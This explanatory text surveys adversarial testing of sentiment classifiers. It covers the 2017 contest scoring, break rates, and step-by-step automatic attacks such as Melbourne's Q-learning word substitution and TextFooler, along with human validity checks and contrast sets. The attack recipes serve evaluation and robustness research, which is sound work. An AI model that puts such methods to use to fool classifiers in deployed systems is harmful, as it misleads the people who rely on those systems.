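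A person's identity can distort a model's judgements even when nobody's reputation is at issue. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements. Attributing a statement to a Chinese person lowered agreement in all four. By contrast, a reviewer who calls a film "an inspiring story for racists" mentions the audience to comment on the film.

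Removing names can also discard useful information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This is bad news from a struggling retailer, but from a profitable technology company it may suggest careful cost management. With the name and number masked, the two announcements look identical.

To measure the loss, they had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' investor calls and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade. A one-standard-deviation rise in the estimate was associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of an actual downgrade when the model read the full text, but only 4.7 or 4.9 points when it read masked versions. Sentiment scores from masked transcripts were also less closely related to share returns. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it was unlikely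 to have memorized the outcomes. But the masking removed figures and dates as well as names, and the figures also mattered.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), however, cites earlier evidence that company names can interfere with predictions of financial sentiment. The two findings are compatible, because a name can supply missing context in one text and override clear evidence in another. Wu and colleagues were also predicting what would happen to a company, and a company's reputation is relevant to that even if the speaker never alludes to it. A review classifier only has to identify the reviewer's opinion, so it should use a reputation only where the reviewer does.

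Masking the name in a review is a rough test of whether the name should affect the sentiment label. "A dull film directed by X" is negative whoever X is, so a classifier that changes its answer when X is replaced with Spielberg is biased. "A chase scene worthy of X" could be praise or mockery depending on who X is, so a classifier can't label it reliably without using the name.

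## How often the pairs broke the systems

The organisers scored each breaker team on how often its pairs broke the six classifiers, and gave more credit for breaking accurate ones. Ettinger and colleagues define the score of team *j* as

$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{acc}_i \times \frac{\text{break}(i,j)}{|D_j|}$$

*N* is the number of classifiers, acc is a classifier's accuracy on ordinary sentences, break(*i*, *j*) is the number of the team's test cases that broke classifier *i*, and |*D*| is the number of test cases the team submitted. If half of a team's test cases broke a classifier, that classifier would contribute 40 points to the average if its accuracy were 80%, and 30 if it were 60%. Utrecht won with 31.17, ahead of Ohio State (28.66), Melbourne (19.28) and VTeX (7.48).

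The published descriptions disagree about the accuracy term. Ettinger et al. describe it as accuracy on the development set, the 500 sentences that builders labelled before the breakers started work. Mahler et al. and Li et al. describe it as the F1 score on the original sentences in each team's pairs. F1 combines precision, the share of sentences given a label that should have it, and recall, the share of sentences that should have a label and are in fact given it.

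The published scores fit F1 better than development accuracy. Li and colleagues list the classifiers' average F1 on each team's original sentences. For Ohio State, multiplying this average, 0.79, by the paper's 36.3% break rate gives the published score of 28.7. The same calculation comes within about 0.1 of the other three teams' scores. Development accuracy couldn't have produced these results, because each classifier has only one such accuracy for all the teams. The classifiers broke in nearly the same proportions on the Utrecht and Ohio State pairs, so using development accuracy would have weighted the two teams almost equally, instead of by 0.84 and 0.79.

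### Counting sentences or pairs

Mahler and colleagues report that their pairs broke the classifiers 72.6% of the time, twice the 36.3% average in the Melbourne paper for the same pairs. The figures differ because the two papers use different denominators.

Ohio State submitted 99 pairs, or 198 sentences. The Melbourne paper gives 35.35% for Strawman, which could mean 35 of 99 pairs or 70 of 198 sentences. But it gives 34.84% for the Dynamic Convolutional Neural Network (DCNN), which matches 69 of 198 but no whole number out of 99. The percentages must therefore be broken pairs divided by total sentences. On that basis, the pairs broke the six classifiers in 431 of 594 attempts (99 pairs for each classifier), or 72.6%.

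A pair contains two sentences but can count as only one break, so dividing breaks by the number of sentences halves every rate and caps it at 50%. The figures in the organisers' overview are also halved this way. The table converts them to break rates, the share of pairs that broke a classifier.

| Breaker team | Pairs | Breaks divided by sentences | Break rate | Average F1 on the original sentences |
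|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | 49 | 37.2% | 74.5% | 0.84 |
| Ohio State | 99 | 36.3% | 72.6% | 0.79 |
| Melbourne | 42 | 25.6% | 51.2% | 0.75 |
| VTeX | 97 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 0.83 |

Ohio State and Melbourne reported how many pairs they submitted. The counts for Utrecht and VTeX are inferred from their percentages. Together, the four counts give the overall rate that Ettinger and colleagues published for each classifier.

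The halving didn't change the order of the teams, but it made the classifiers look better than they were. Li and colleagues concluded that about a third of the breakers' examples broke the systems. But over all 287 pairs, the average break rate was 51%, and for the two teams that wrote their pairs by hand it was over 70%.

Utrecht's break rate was only two percentage points above Ohio State's. About two thirds of the gap between their scores came from the weighting, because the classifiers did better on the original sentences Utrecht had chosen.

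### What guessing would achieve

A break rate of 72.6% is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. A classifier that flips a coin for each sentence has a one-in-four chance of getting both sentences in a pair right and the same chance of getting both wrong. The other half of the time, it gets exactly one right, which counts as a break. This holds whether or not the correct label changes between the two sentences.

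A classifier that always gives the same label does worse, because it breaks on every label-changing pair, and 87 of Ohio State's 99 pairs were of that kind.

| Classifier | Label-changing pairs | Label-preserving pairs | Ohio State's 99 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always gives the same label | 100% | 0% | 87.9% |
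| Average of the six in the contest | 77–83% | 0–38% | 72.6% |

Mahler and colleagues report that none of their 12 label-preserving pairs broke more than three classifiers, and that three of the 12 broke none. Label-preserving pairs therefore account for at most 27 of the 431 breaks, and the 87 label-changing pairs account for the rest, which gives the ranges in the last row.

The classifiers therefore broke on about four in five of the label-changing pairs, usually by giving both sentences the same answer. These unchanged answers account for most of their high break rate.

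All six classifiers would have had a lower break rate on these pairs if they had guessed at random. Guessing would have labelled only half of the original sentences correctly, though, while the classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.79 on them. If F1 is close to accuracy, a break rate of 72.6% means that they got at most about 48% of the edited sentences right. Mahler and colleagues did find a dramatic drop for every classifier.

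Consistency counts only the pairs where both answers are right, so the same-label classifier would score zero on label-changing pairs. But consistency can add little information when a classifier is accurate on single sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model on existing pairs of reviews with edits that reversed the sentiment. The model labelled 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited versions correctly. It got both right in 87.7% of pairs, close to the 87.9% expected if its errors on the two were unrelated. Under the contest's rule, that is a break rate of about 12%. Nobody wrote those edits to defeat a classifier, so comparing this rate with Ohio State's 72.6% doesn't show how much classifiers improved in nine years.

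### The six classifiers

The next table gives the number of pairs that broke each classifier, calculated from the Melbourne paper's percentages. The F1 scores come from Ettinger and colleagues and cover original and edited sentences together.

| Classifier | Utrecht (49) | Ohio State (99) | Melbourne (42) | VTeX (97) | Break rate, all pairs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based CNN | 33 | 70 | 19 | 18 | 48.8% | 0.518 |
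| Bag-of-n-grams | 36 | 76 | 17 | 13 | 49.5% | 0.510 |
| DCNN | 36 | 69 | 18 | 21 | 50.2% | 0.483 |
| Strawman | 39 | 70 | 19 | 18 | 50.9% | 0.528 |
| RNTN | 36 | 68 | 23 | 22 | 51.9% | 0.457 |
| Sentence-based CNN | 39 | 78 | 33 | 14 | 57.1% | 0.490 |

The two CNNs are Melbourne's convolutional networks, and RNTN is the network that builds a grammatical tree. The numbers of pairs that broke five of the six systems are within nine of one another. The sentence-based CNN did noticeably worse, largely because Melbourne's program had developed the Melbourne pairs by attacking that network. Without those pairs, the break rates range from 49.4% for the phrase-based CNN to 53.5% for the sentence-based one.

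This weakens one of Li and colleagues' conclusions. They considered the sentence-based network less robust because labels for whole sentences are less precise than labels for phrases, which makes it easier for the network to learn accidental patterns. On the other teams' pairs, the sentence-based network broke only ten more times than the phrase-based one, out of 245, and on VTeX's pairs it did better.

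The totals also show no advantage for the more elaborate designs. Strawman, which averages words and pairs of adjacent words, had the best F1, and RNTN had the worst. RNTN had the lowest break rate on Ohio State's pairs, but Mahler and colleagues suspected that neutral answers were part of the reason.

### How neutral answers hide failures

Two of the classifiers sometimes answered "neutral", which always counted as wrong. Mahler and colleagues identify them only by number, but the published rates show that one was RNTN. The other was probably DCNN, which had the next lowest break rate on Ohio State's pairs. Strawman and Melbourne's phrase-based CNN avoided the problem because Cho and Li and colleagues had removed the neutral phrases from their training data.

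Suppose an edit turns a positive sentence into a negative one, and a classifier labels both versions positive. It gets the first right and the second wrong, which counts as a break. If it labels both neutral, it gets both wrong and the pair doesn't count as a break, so its break rate is lower even though it made one more mistake.

Two examples from Ettinger and colleagues show that a neutral answer can either prevent a break or cause one. In one pair, Melbourne rearranged the words of a positive sentence to make it negative. RNTN called the original negative and the edited version neutral, which didn't count as a break because both answers were wrong. If it had correctly called the edited version negative, it would have broken. In the other pair, Melbourne replaced "unexpected delight" with "thrill", which keeps the sentence positive. RNTN labelled the original correctly but called the edited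 version neutral, so it broke.

On Ohio State's pairs, neutral answers probably prevented more breaks than they caused, because most of the pairs were label-changing and the classifiers mostly failed to respond to the edits. The overall results are consistent with this. If F1 is used as a rough substitute for accuracy, RNTN got both sentences wrong in about 28% of all pairs and Strawman in about 22%. The two had almost the same break rate, but Strawman got both sentences right in about 27% of pairs and RNTN in about 20%.

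### The pairs that didn't work

Of Ohio State's 99 pairs, 72 broke at least four of the six classifiers. Even if the other 27 pairs each broke three, the most they could have, the 72 must have broken an average of at least five each. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that, across the whole contest, most successful pairs tended to break multiple systems.

The 27 less effective pairs include all 12 label-preserving ones. Mahler and colleagues had tried to make the sentiment of these sentences harder to recognise without changing it, but thought they had left too many clues to the original sentiment. Another, simpler reason is that a classifier that ignores an edit never breaks on these 12 pairs, but always breaks on the other 87, where the edit changes the label.

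Among the 27, Mahler and colleagues also counted eight pairs that changed word meanings and seven that involved world knowledge. They concluded that these pairs may have been easier than expected. That seems reasonable for edits that add an obvious word of praise or blame, but a pair can also go unbroken because a classifier got both sentences wrong.

Four pairs broke no classifier. Three of them were negative in both versions: the pairs about "the worst movies of the year", *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, and a film "big on slogans". Mahler and colleagues said that, in hindsight, they should have left out such examples, because a classifier could succeed on them just by detecting negative keywords.

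They gave the same explanation for the fourth pair, but it fits less well. The original reviewer advises people to learn as little as possible about the film beforehand, but adds that they "really should see it". The edited version is just "The less you know about this movie, the better." Without the recommendation, the correct label changes from positive to negative. Both versions contain "the less you know" and "the better", so a classifier that got both right must have responded to the part that the edit removed, perhaps by treating "really should see it" as a sign of praise. The pair is still a weak test, but unlike the other three, it requires a change of answer.

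### Which kind of edit was hardest

Mahler and colleagues found that their pragmatic edits had the highest break rate and their world-knowledge edits the lowest. They named semantic and pragmatic edits as the two most difficult kinds, so changes to word form and sentence structure ranked third.

This ranking is fragile because many of the pairs could plausibly go in a different category, including the ones with "just willing enough", "keep trying to" and the brick. With 99 pairs in four categories, the average category has about 25, so moving a few pairs could change its rate by several points.

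A category could also rank lower because more of its pairs were label-preserving, rather than because its edits were easier to understand. If five of the 25 pairs in a category were label-preserving, a classifier that ignored every edit would break on only 80% of the category, compared with 100% of a category with no such pairs. Mahler and colleagues don't report how the 12 label-preserving pairs were distributed across categories.

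The Utrecht results can't settle the matter, because Staliūnaitė and Bonfil grouped the edits differently and didn't report how often each kind broke the systems.

### Why there was no significance test

Mahler and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between classifiers or between kinds of edit were statistically significant, partly because every classifier had labelled the same sentences, so the results weren't independent. The four pairs that broke none of the six classifiers illustrate this. If each classifier had an independent 72.6% chance of breaking on each pair, only about four pairs in 10,000 would break none of them.

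The simplest statistical tests can't be used when two systems are tested on the same items, but other methods can. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the systems item by item. If both tend to fail on the same items, this comparison is more precise than one using separate sets of items.

On Ohio State's pairs, for example, the sentence-based CNN broke 78 times and RNTN 68 times. If the CNN broke on ten pairs that RNTN handled correctly, and their results matched on all the others, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. If instead only the CNN broke on 20 pairs and only RNTN broke on ten others, chance could plausibly explain it. Telling these cases apart would require each system's results on the individual pairs, not just the totals.

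With six classifiers, there are 15 such comparisons, so at least one difference is likely to look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends first testing for any difference among all the systems. One option for right-or-wrong answers is the Friedman test, which ranks the systems on each item. If the test shows a difference, the researcher can compare the systems two at a time, using a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons. When Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 differences initially appeared significant, but only three remained significant after this correction.

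Comparing kinds of edit is harder, because the number of pairs matters more than the number of answers. Testing six classifiers on 25 pairs gives 150 results, but if the classifiers tend to fail on the same pairs, these contain much less information than 150 independent results. Miller describes a similar problem with reading tests that have several questions about the same passage. On one such test, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, a measure of uncertainty.

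Categories of this size would need wide error bars even for a single classifier. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed in simulations that the usual formula makes error bars too narrow for small tests, and they recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. For a classifier that fails on 18 of 25 pairs, or 72%, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 52% to 86%, so differences of a few percentage points between categories would mean very little.

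Mahler and colleagues' other, more serious reason is that they didn't know whether their examples were representative of the difficult sentences that occur naturally. Better statistics can't fix that. A significance test treats the items as a sample from a larger population. The team chose sentences it could edit and wrote changes that it expected to cause errors, so the population would at best be other pairs that the same people might have written in the same way. Even a clearly significant result wouldn't show that pragmatic difficulties cause more errors than missing knowledge does in ordinary film reviews.

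## How hand-built pairs differ from automatic attacks

An automatic attack is a program that searches for edits that make a given system err. Most such programs try to change the system's answer without changing the gold label. A successful attack exposes oversensitivity, because the classifier has changed its answer in response to an edit that doesn't affect the sentiment. Label-changing pairs expose the opposite fault, insensitivity, when a classifier gives both sentences the same answer even though their sentiment differs.

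In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) formally define the two errors, which they call "fickle" and "obstinate". In the table, *f* gives the system's label, *O* gives the correct label, *x* is a sentence that the system labelled correctly, and *x′* is the edited version.

| Error | System's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Oversensitivity | *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) | *O*(*x′*) = *O*(*x*) |
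| Insensitivity | *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) | *O*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x*) |

A system that correctly ignores a harmless edit can still miss one that reverses the verdict. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." The language model BERT, trained on film reviews, changed its answer when "film" became "films". A program that only counts words would pass this test as long as neither word had much weight. But it would fail if "skip" and "buy" changed places, because the new sentence recommends the film and would still get the same score, since it contains the same words.

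Training a model to avoid oversensitivity can make it more insensitive. Chen and colleagues showed this on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they randomly replaced words with near-synonyms and kept the labels. The success rate of a synonym attack on BERT fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of an attack that swapped one word for its antonym rose from 56% to 63% for BERT, and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa. This is probably because the training teaches a model to treat similar sentences alike, and a sentence with an antonym swapped in can look very similar to the original.

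BERT's accuracy on ordinary sentences hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. Chen and colleagues then trained models to represent synonym edits as close to the original and antonym edits as far from it. This lowered the antonym attack's success rate on BERT to about 35%. The synonym attack succeeded about 26% of the time, still less often than on the normally trained model.

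### The Melbourne method

The University of Melbourne's program attacked one of the team's own classifiers, the convolutional network trained on whole sentences. Li and colleagues started from an objective borrowed from research on image recognition:

$$\min_{h}\; L_s\big(h(x),\,1-l\big)+\alpha\cdot\text{distance}\big(h(x),x\big)$$

Here *x* is the original sentence, *h*(*x*) is the edited one, and *l* is the correct label, written as 0 or 1, so 1 − *l* is the opposite label. The loss *L* measures how far the system *s* is from giving that opposite label. The first term is small when the edit pushes the system towards the opposite label, and the second is small when the edit changes little. The constant α sets the balance between them.

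With an image, a program can approach this goal gradually by slightly adjusting every pixel. Words don't allow this, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "dull" to "fresh". Li and colleagues tried to solve the problem directly with simulated annealing, a general search method that makes random changes and becomes pickier over time, but it tended to produce nonsense. They therefore divided the work into steps:

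1. The program goes through a sentence and decides whether to remove or keep each word. It learns to do this by Q-learning, a method that estimates from repeated trials how much reward each action will bring.
2. The reward is the difference in the network's loss between the original sentence and the words that remain, with a penalty for each word removed. The program therefore learns to pick out the few words that the network depends on most.
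3. For each chosen word, the program looks up synonyms in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and tests whether they push the network towards the wrong answer. It also looks for antonyms that the network doesn't recognise, so that the sentiment changes but the answer stays the same.
4. The team discards pairs that change the loss by less than 1. An edit that only just fools this network is unlikely to fool the others.
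5. People remove garbled sentences and those with a wrong or unclear label, and correct small grammatical errors.

The antonyms in step 3 let this attack test for insensitivity as well as oversensitivity. The last step was necessary because the program produced sentences such as "I don't like this lovely movie", which is grammatical but contradicts itself unless it is ironic.

Only 42 pairs survived from 521 sentences, about 8%, and Li and colleagues wrote that they couldn't really call the automatic approach a success. The manual work may have gone beyond small corrections, because one published pair puts the words in a different order, which removing and replacing words would not normally do.

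The edits that worked best resemble those a linguist might write. "If you love to waste your time" confused most of the systems because "love" is usually favourable. Another edit used "on the rocks", meaning in trouble, and Li and colleagues suspected that systems had learned "rock" as a word of praise.

### VTeX's rewriting network

VTeX used a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads one sentence and writes another. According to the company's description, which Ettinger and colleagues published, VTeX first trained the network to copy sentences from a collection of film reviews. It then made three versions by retraining the network on all the sentences in the contest's training data, only the positive ones, or only the negative ones. VTeX hoped that imperfect copying would shift the sentiment, so that a network last trained on positive sentences might make a negative sentence more positive.

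About half the rewritten sentences contained a placeholder for an unknown word, so VTeX discarded them. Many others were exact copies. About 150 changed sentences remained, and people chose 100 that they considered meaningful.

This process didn't use a classifier at any step, so it wasn't an attack in the strict sense. This may be why VTeX's pairs had the lowest break rate in the contest. Some of the breaks are also weak evidence that the edit fooled a system. One pair replaces "sticky" in "wrapped in such a sticky package" and changes the label from negative to positive. It broke three systems, but two of them, DCNN and RNTN, misclassified the original sentence and classified the edited one correctly.

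### Transfer between systems

An automatic attack finds weaknesses in one system that other systems may not share. The contest allows a direct comparison because all six classifiers labelled the same pairs.

| Classifier | Break rate, Melbourne's pairs | Break rate, Ohio State's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-based CNN (Melbourne's target) | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| RNTN | 54.8% | 68.7% |
| Phrase-based CNN | 45.2% | 70.7% |
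| Strawman | 45.2% | 70.7% |
| DCNN | 42.9% | 69.7% |
| Bag-of-n-grams | 40.5% | 76.8% |

Melbourne's pairs broke the other five systems only 45.7% of the time on average, 33 percentage points less often than they broke the target network. The target network was somewhat weaker in general, since Ohio State's pairs also broke it more often than the other five, but the average gap for those pairs was only about 7 points.

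The phrase-based network is the most informative comparison because it differs from the target only in its training data. Melbourne's pairs broke it no more often than they broke Strawman, so the attack seems to have exploited what the target learned from whole sentences more than any general weakness of convolutional networks.

The six classifiers also did worse on Melbourne's original sentences than on any other team's. An attack succeeds most easily where a system is already unsure, so the search may have favoured hard sentences. A pair doesn't count as a break if a classifier gets both versions wrong, which would lower the break rates for the five other systems.

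### TextFooler

TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, also finds the important words first and then replaces them, but without reinforcement learning. It needs only the system's answers and confidence scores:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the system's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this effect.
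2. Take the most important word and collect up to 50 words with similar meanings, according to a numerical representation of the vocabulary.
3. Keep the candidates that have the same part of speech and leave the whole sentence similar enough to the original by an automatic measure.
4. If any candidate changes the system's answer, choose the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning and stop. Otherwise, use the candidate that lowers the system's confidence most and go on to the next word.

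On single sentences from film reviews, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% and a convolutional network's from 78.0% to 2.8%. It changed about three words in an average 20-word sentence. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random instead of by importance, BERT still got 68.3% right, so most of the drop in accuracy came from targeting the words that particular system relied on.

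Jin and colleagues found that texts that fooled one system also fooled others to a moderate degree, which varied with the models and the task. On full-length film reviews, BERT scored 90.2% on texts that had fooled the convolutional network, almost the same as its 90.9% on ordinary reviews. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 74.9% on texts that had fooled a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. This effect was stronger when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Three models that scored 84–89% on ordinary examples of that task scored 49–68% on examples that had fooled one of the others.

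TextFooler also skips very common words such as "the" and "when". Standard lists of such words include "not" and "too", so the attack generally doesn't change polarity shifters, as many of the hand-written pairs did.

### What people found when they checked

An oversensitivity test is valid only if the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged. Jin and colleagues had two judges check 100 altered film-review sentences and reported that the labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. The judges rated the similarity in meaning between the two versions at an average of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.

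Morris and colleagues repeated the check, but asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the changes preserved the meaning. They argued that people will call two texts "similar" if they differ by only a few words, even when the meaning has changed. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, which is closer to "not sure" than to "agree". For half of the texts, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original. When judges saw a mixture of real and altered film-review sentences, they told them apart correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

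In one example, an automatic attack changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's answer changed from positive to negative, and this counted as a successful attack. But a reader would probably call the altered sentence negative too, which would make BERT's answer correct.

Morris and colleagues then ran the attack with a grammar checker and much stricter similarity requirements, set with the help of human ratings. Its success rate against BERT on film-review sentences fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that such strict requirements also exclude replacements that people accept, so the 10.6% figure may underestimate BERT's oversensitivity.

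Hauser and colleagues examined four attacks on BERT, using news articles and business reviews. People rated word swaps individually and, when shown the surrounding text, accepted only 24% of TextFooler's. An attack usually swaps several words, and the researchers counted it as valid only if every swap was acceptable. If each swap independently has a 24% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all are acceptable is about 6% for two swaps and 1% for three. After accounting for how many words each attack changed, they estimated that 96–99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

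That figure differs from the share of wrong labels because a swap can change a sentence's meaning without changing its sentiment. For example, changing "the soup was superb" to "the stew was superb" could still be a fair test of a sentiment classifier. The estimate also assumes that the swaps are independent, although Hauser and colleagues argue that this, if anything, makes the attacks look better than they are.

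The best evidence on labels comes from AdvGLUE, a collection of altered sentences described in *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Five people labelled each sentence that reached the human check, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label. The table covers five attacks on film-review sentences, and its figures are calculated from the share of sentences that each filter removed.

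| Attack | How it changes words | People confirmed the original label | People agreed on a different label | No clear agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | typing errors | 78% | 4% | 18% |
| CompAttack | a mixture of methods | 50% | 12% | 37% |
| BERT-Attack | words BERT predicts in that position | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| TextFooler | words with similar representations | 37% | 21% | 42% |
| SememePSO | words from a database of meanings | 35% | 25% | 40% |

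Typing errors were much less likely than synonyms to change a sentence's sentiment, presumably because a reader can correct "bybble" to "bubble". For TextFooler, people confirmed the label in little more than a third of cases, compared with the 92% agreement Jin and colleagues had reported. But the samples differ, because Wang and colleagues had already discarded sentences with many changed words and those that failed to fool two other models. Sentences that fool several models may be more likely to have lost their original sentiment.

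For sentiment, Wang and colleagues' filters removed about 90% of the generated sentences, most of them before a person had judged them. On average, 62% of all the generated sentences failed to fool the other models, 16% had too many changed words, and people rejected only 12%. Their summary that around 90% of generated examples either changed the meaning or misled people therefore overstates what people found for sentiment.

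Even after this filtering, a large version of BERT scored 33.0% on the AdvGLUE sentiment sentences, compared with 93.2% on ordinary ones, and the best model scored 66.8%. The set also included hand-written sentences and irrelevant additions such as web links. A randomly chosen human judge agreed with the majority on about 87% of the sentences that had passed the human check.

Developers can defend against synonym attacks by training on similar edits. Hauser and colleagues reduced TextFooler's success rate on business reviews from 90.5% to 29.8% by including random word swaps in the training data, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But Chen and colleagues found that insensitivity rose after similar training, so developers should also test such a classifier on label-changing edits before calling it robust.

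### Writing a test with a system in view

All the breakers in the 2017 contest could see how the classifiers had labelled 500 ordinary sentences. These labels can help a writer look for a system's limits instead of guessing at them. But a test that targets one system's errors is unfair to that system when it is compared with others, as the sentence-based network's results on Melbourne's pairs show.

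Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, measured how much difference it makes to consult the system being attacked. The systems they tested answered questions about a paragraph. The researchers added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For a question about where Tesla moved in 1880, the added sentence might say where someone else moved in 1881. Crowd workers corrected the sentences and rejected any that were ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer, which left up to five for each question. One version of the test added one of these at random, and the other added whichever one made the system's answer worst.

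| Added sentence | Average F1, four systems | F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| Chosen at random | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| Chosen for the worst answer | 31.3 | 79.5 |

Almost three quarters of the systems' drop occurred without the tester consulting them. People's scores fell much further in the last row, but mostly because of mistakes unrelated to the added sentence. Anyone who answers five versions of a question will occasionally get one wrong, and a tester who records only the worst answer will count every such mistake. Choosing test items by their results therefore exaggerates the failure rate of both people and programs.

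One remedy is to develop a test on some systems and report results on others. Jia and Liang developed theirs on four systems, then ran it on twelve more. Across all sixteen, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when they chose the most damaging added sentence for each system.

Another remedy is to keep only items that fool several systems, as Wang and colleagues did for AdvGLUE. They acknowledged the concern that a new model could do well simply by making different errors from the models used to build the test. They responded that ELECTRA, which they hadn't attacked, scored lower overall than RoBERTa, one of the types they had. On the sentiment sentences, ELECTRA scored 58.6% and RoBERTa 58.5%. This is good evidence that the models shared weaknesses, but it doesn't show how common those weaknesses are, because the researchers threw away most of the edits that the models handled well.

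The hand-written contest pairs had some of the same advantage without such a filter. Their writers chose constructions they expected to be difficult for any system, and the break rates were high on all six systems.

### Cost, scale and the cause of a failure

Writing pairs by hand is slow. The contest organisers asked for 100 pairs, and Mahler and colleagues found it hard to produce that many, even with eight authors and three other contributors. Many of their edits needed a particular construction or idiom, and the 521 available sentences contained few examples of each. TextFooler produced 7,382 altered sentences from 9,595 film-review sentences in the experiments by Morris and colleagues. Its strict version still produced 825, almost three times as many as the four contest teams submitted in total. But nearly all of these altered sentences test only whether a classifier keeps its answer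 when a word is replaced by a near-synonym.

The hand-written sentences may be unnatural too. Mahler and colleagues tried to make theirs sound like real reviews but had no way to measure whether they succeeded, and they acknowledged that it is probably easier to break a system with unnatural sentences. They could have asked judges to pick out the altered sentences from a mixture, as Morris and colleagues did. The same judges could also have checked the gold labels. Ettinger and colleagues recommended that future contests have outsiders check the labels, perhaps only for pairs that a builder or another breaker disputed.

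The main advantage of a hand-written pair is that its author can say in advance what a failure would mean. The contest encouraged breakers to give a reason for each edit, and the published examples from Ohio State and Utrecht include one, though those from Melbourne and VTeX don't. Ettinger and colleagues found it harder to tell why systems failed on Melbourne's reordered sentence because the changes were more diffuse. An automatic attack stops at any edit that causes an error, whether or not the edit corresponds to a linguistic phenomenon. BERT is wrong to change its answer when "film" becomes "films", but that error doesn't identify a construction that BERT can't interpret.

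Even when a person writes the pair, it can be unclear which change made the system fail. In the Ohio State pair, the edit that turned a romantic comedy into a horror film also turned an insult into praise. An automatic edit that replaces one word can be easier to interpret than a hand-written edit that changes several things.

### Meaning-preserving rewrites and language models

Researchers now often use one language model to rewrite test questions for others. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on original and rewritten versions of three question-answering tests, none of which involved sentiment. Llama-3.3-70B made the rewrites, either by replacing words with synonyms or by rearranging the grammar, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

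| Test | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.72 percentage points | 1.64 percentage points |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 3.38 F1 points | 2.72 F1 points |
| AMEGA, medical cases scored out of 50 | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues concluded that language models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract linguistic competence. But this conclusion depends on the rewrites keeping the original meaning, and some of them don't. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option changed from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are names of theories, so a psychology student with a good grasp of language might hesitate over the new versions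 too.

The SQuAD results support this explanation. There, the researchers prohibited changing the answer's words in the passage, and synonyms did only slightly more harm than new grammar. The large gap appeared on MMLU, where the rewriting model could alter the answer options. The tests also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. A fairer estimate would need people to check the rewrites, as they did for AdvGLUE.

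On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop. But the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing among four options would achieve. On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less.

Unlike TextFooler's edits, these rewrites were not selected to cause the most errors. The drops therefore measure the effect of a typical rewrite, and a deliberate attack would probably do more damage. Kostić and colleagues tested only oversensitivity, whereas Huang, Padó and Weeber's experiment on policy statements included both edits that preserved the meaning and edits that reversed it.

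## Contrast sets and later hand-edited tests

After the 2017 contest, researchers kept editing test items by hand but changed who did the editing and how they scored the results. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that the experts who build a test set should also make small edits to its items, usually ones that change the gold label. They called the edited items a contrast set and created contrast sets for ten existing tests, including one of film reviews.

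### A local decision boundary

A sentiment classifier divides all possible texts into positive and negative ones, and the border between the two is its decision boundary. An ordinary test set samples texts from a wide area but leaves gaps, so a classifier with a crude boundary can still score well. Since nobody can fill every gap, Gardner and colleagues suggested looking closely at the area around individual test items. They defined the local decision boundary around a text *x* as

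$$\{(x',y') \mid d(x,x')<\varepsilon\}$$

Here *x′* is any text whose distance *d* from the original is less than a small limit ε, and *y′* is its correct label. A contrast set is any sample of these texts. There is no agreed formula for the distance between two texts, so in practice an expert decides what counts as a small edit.

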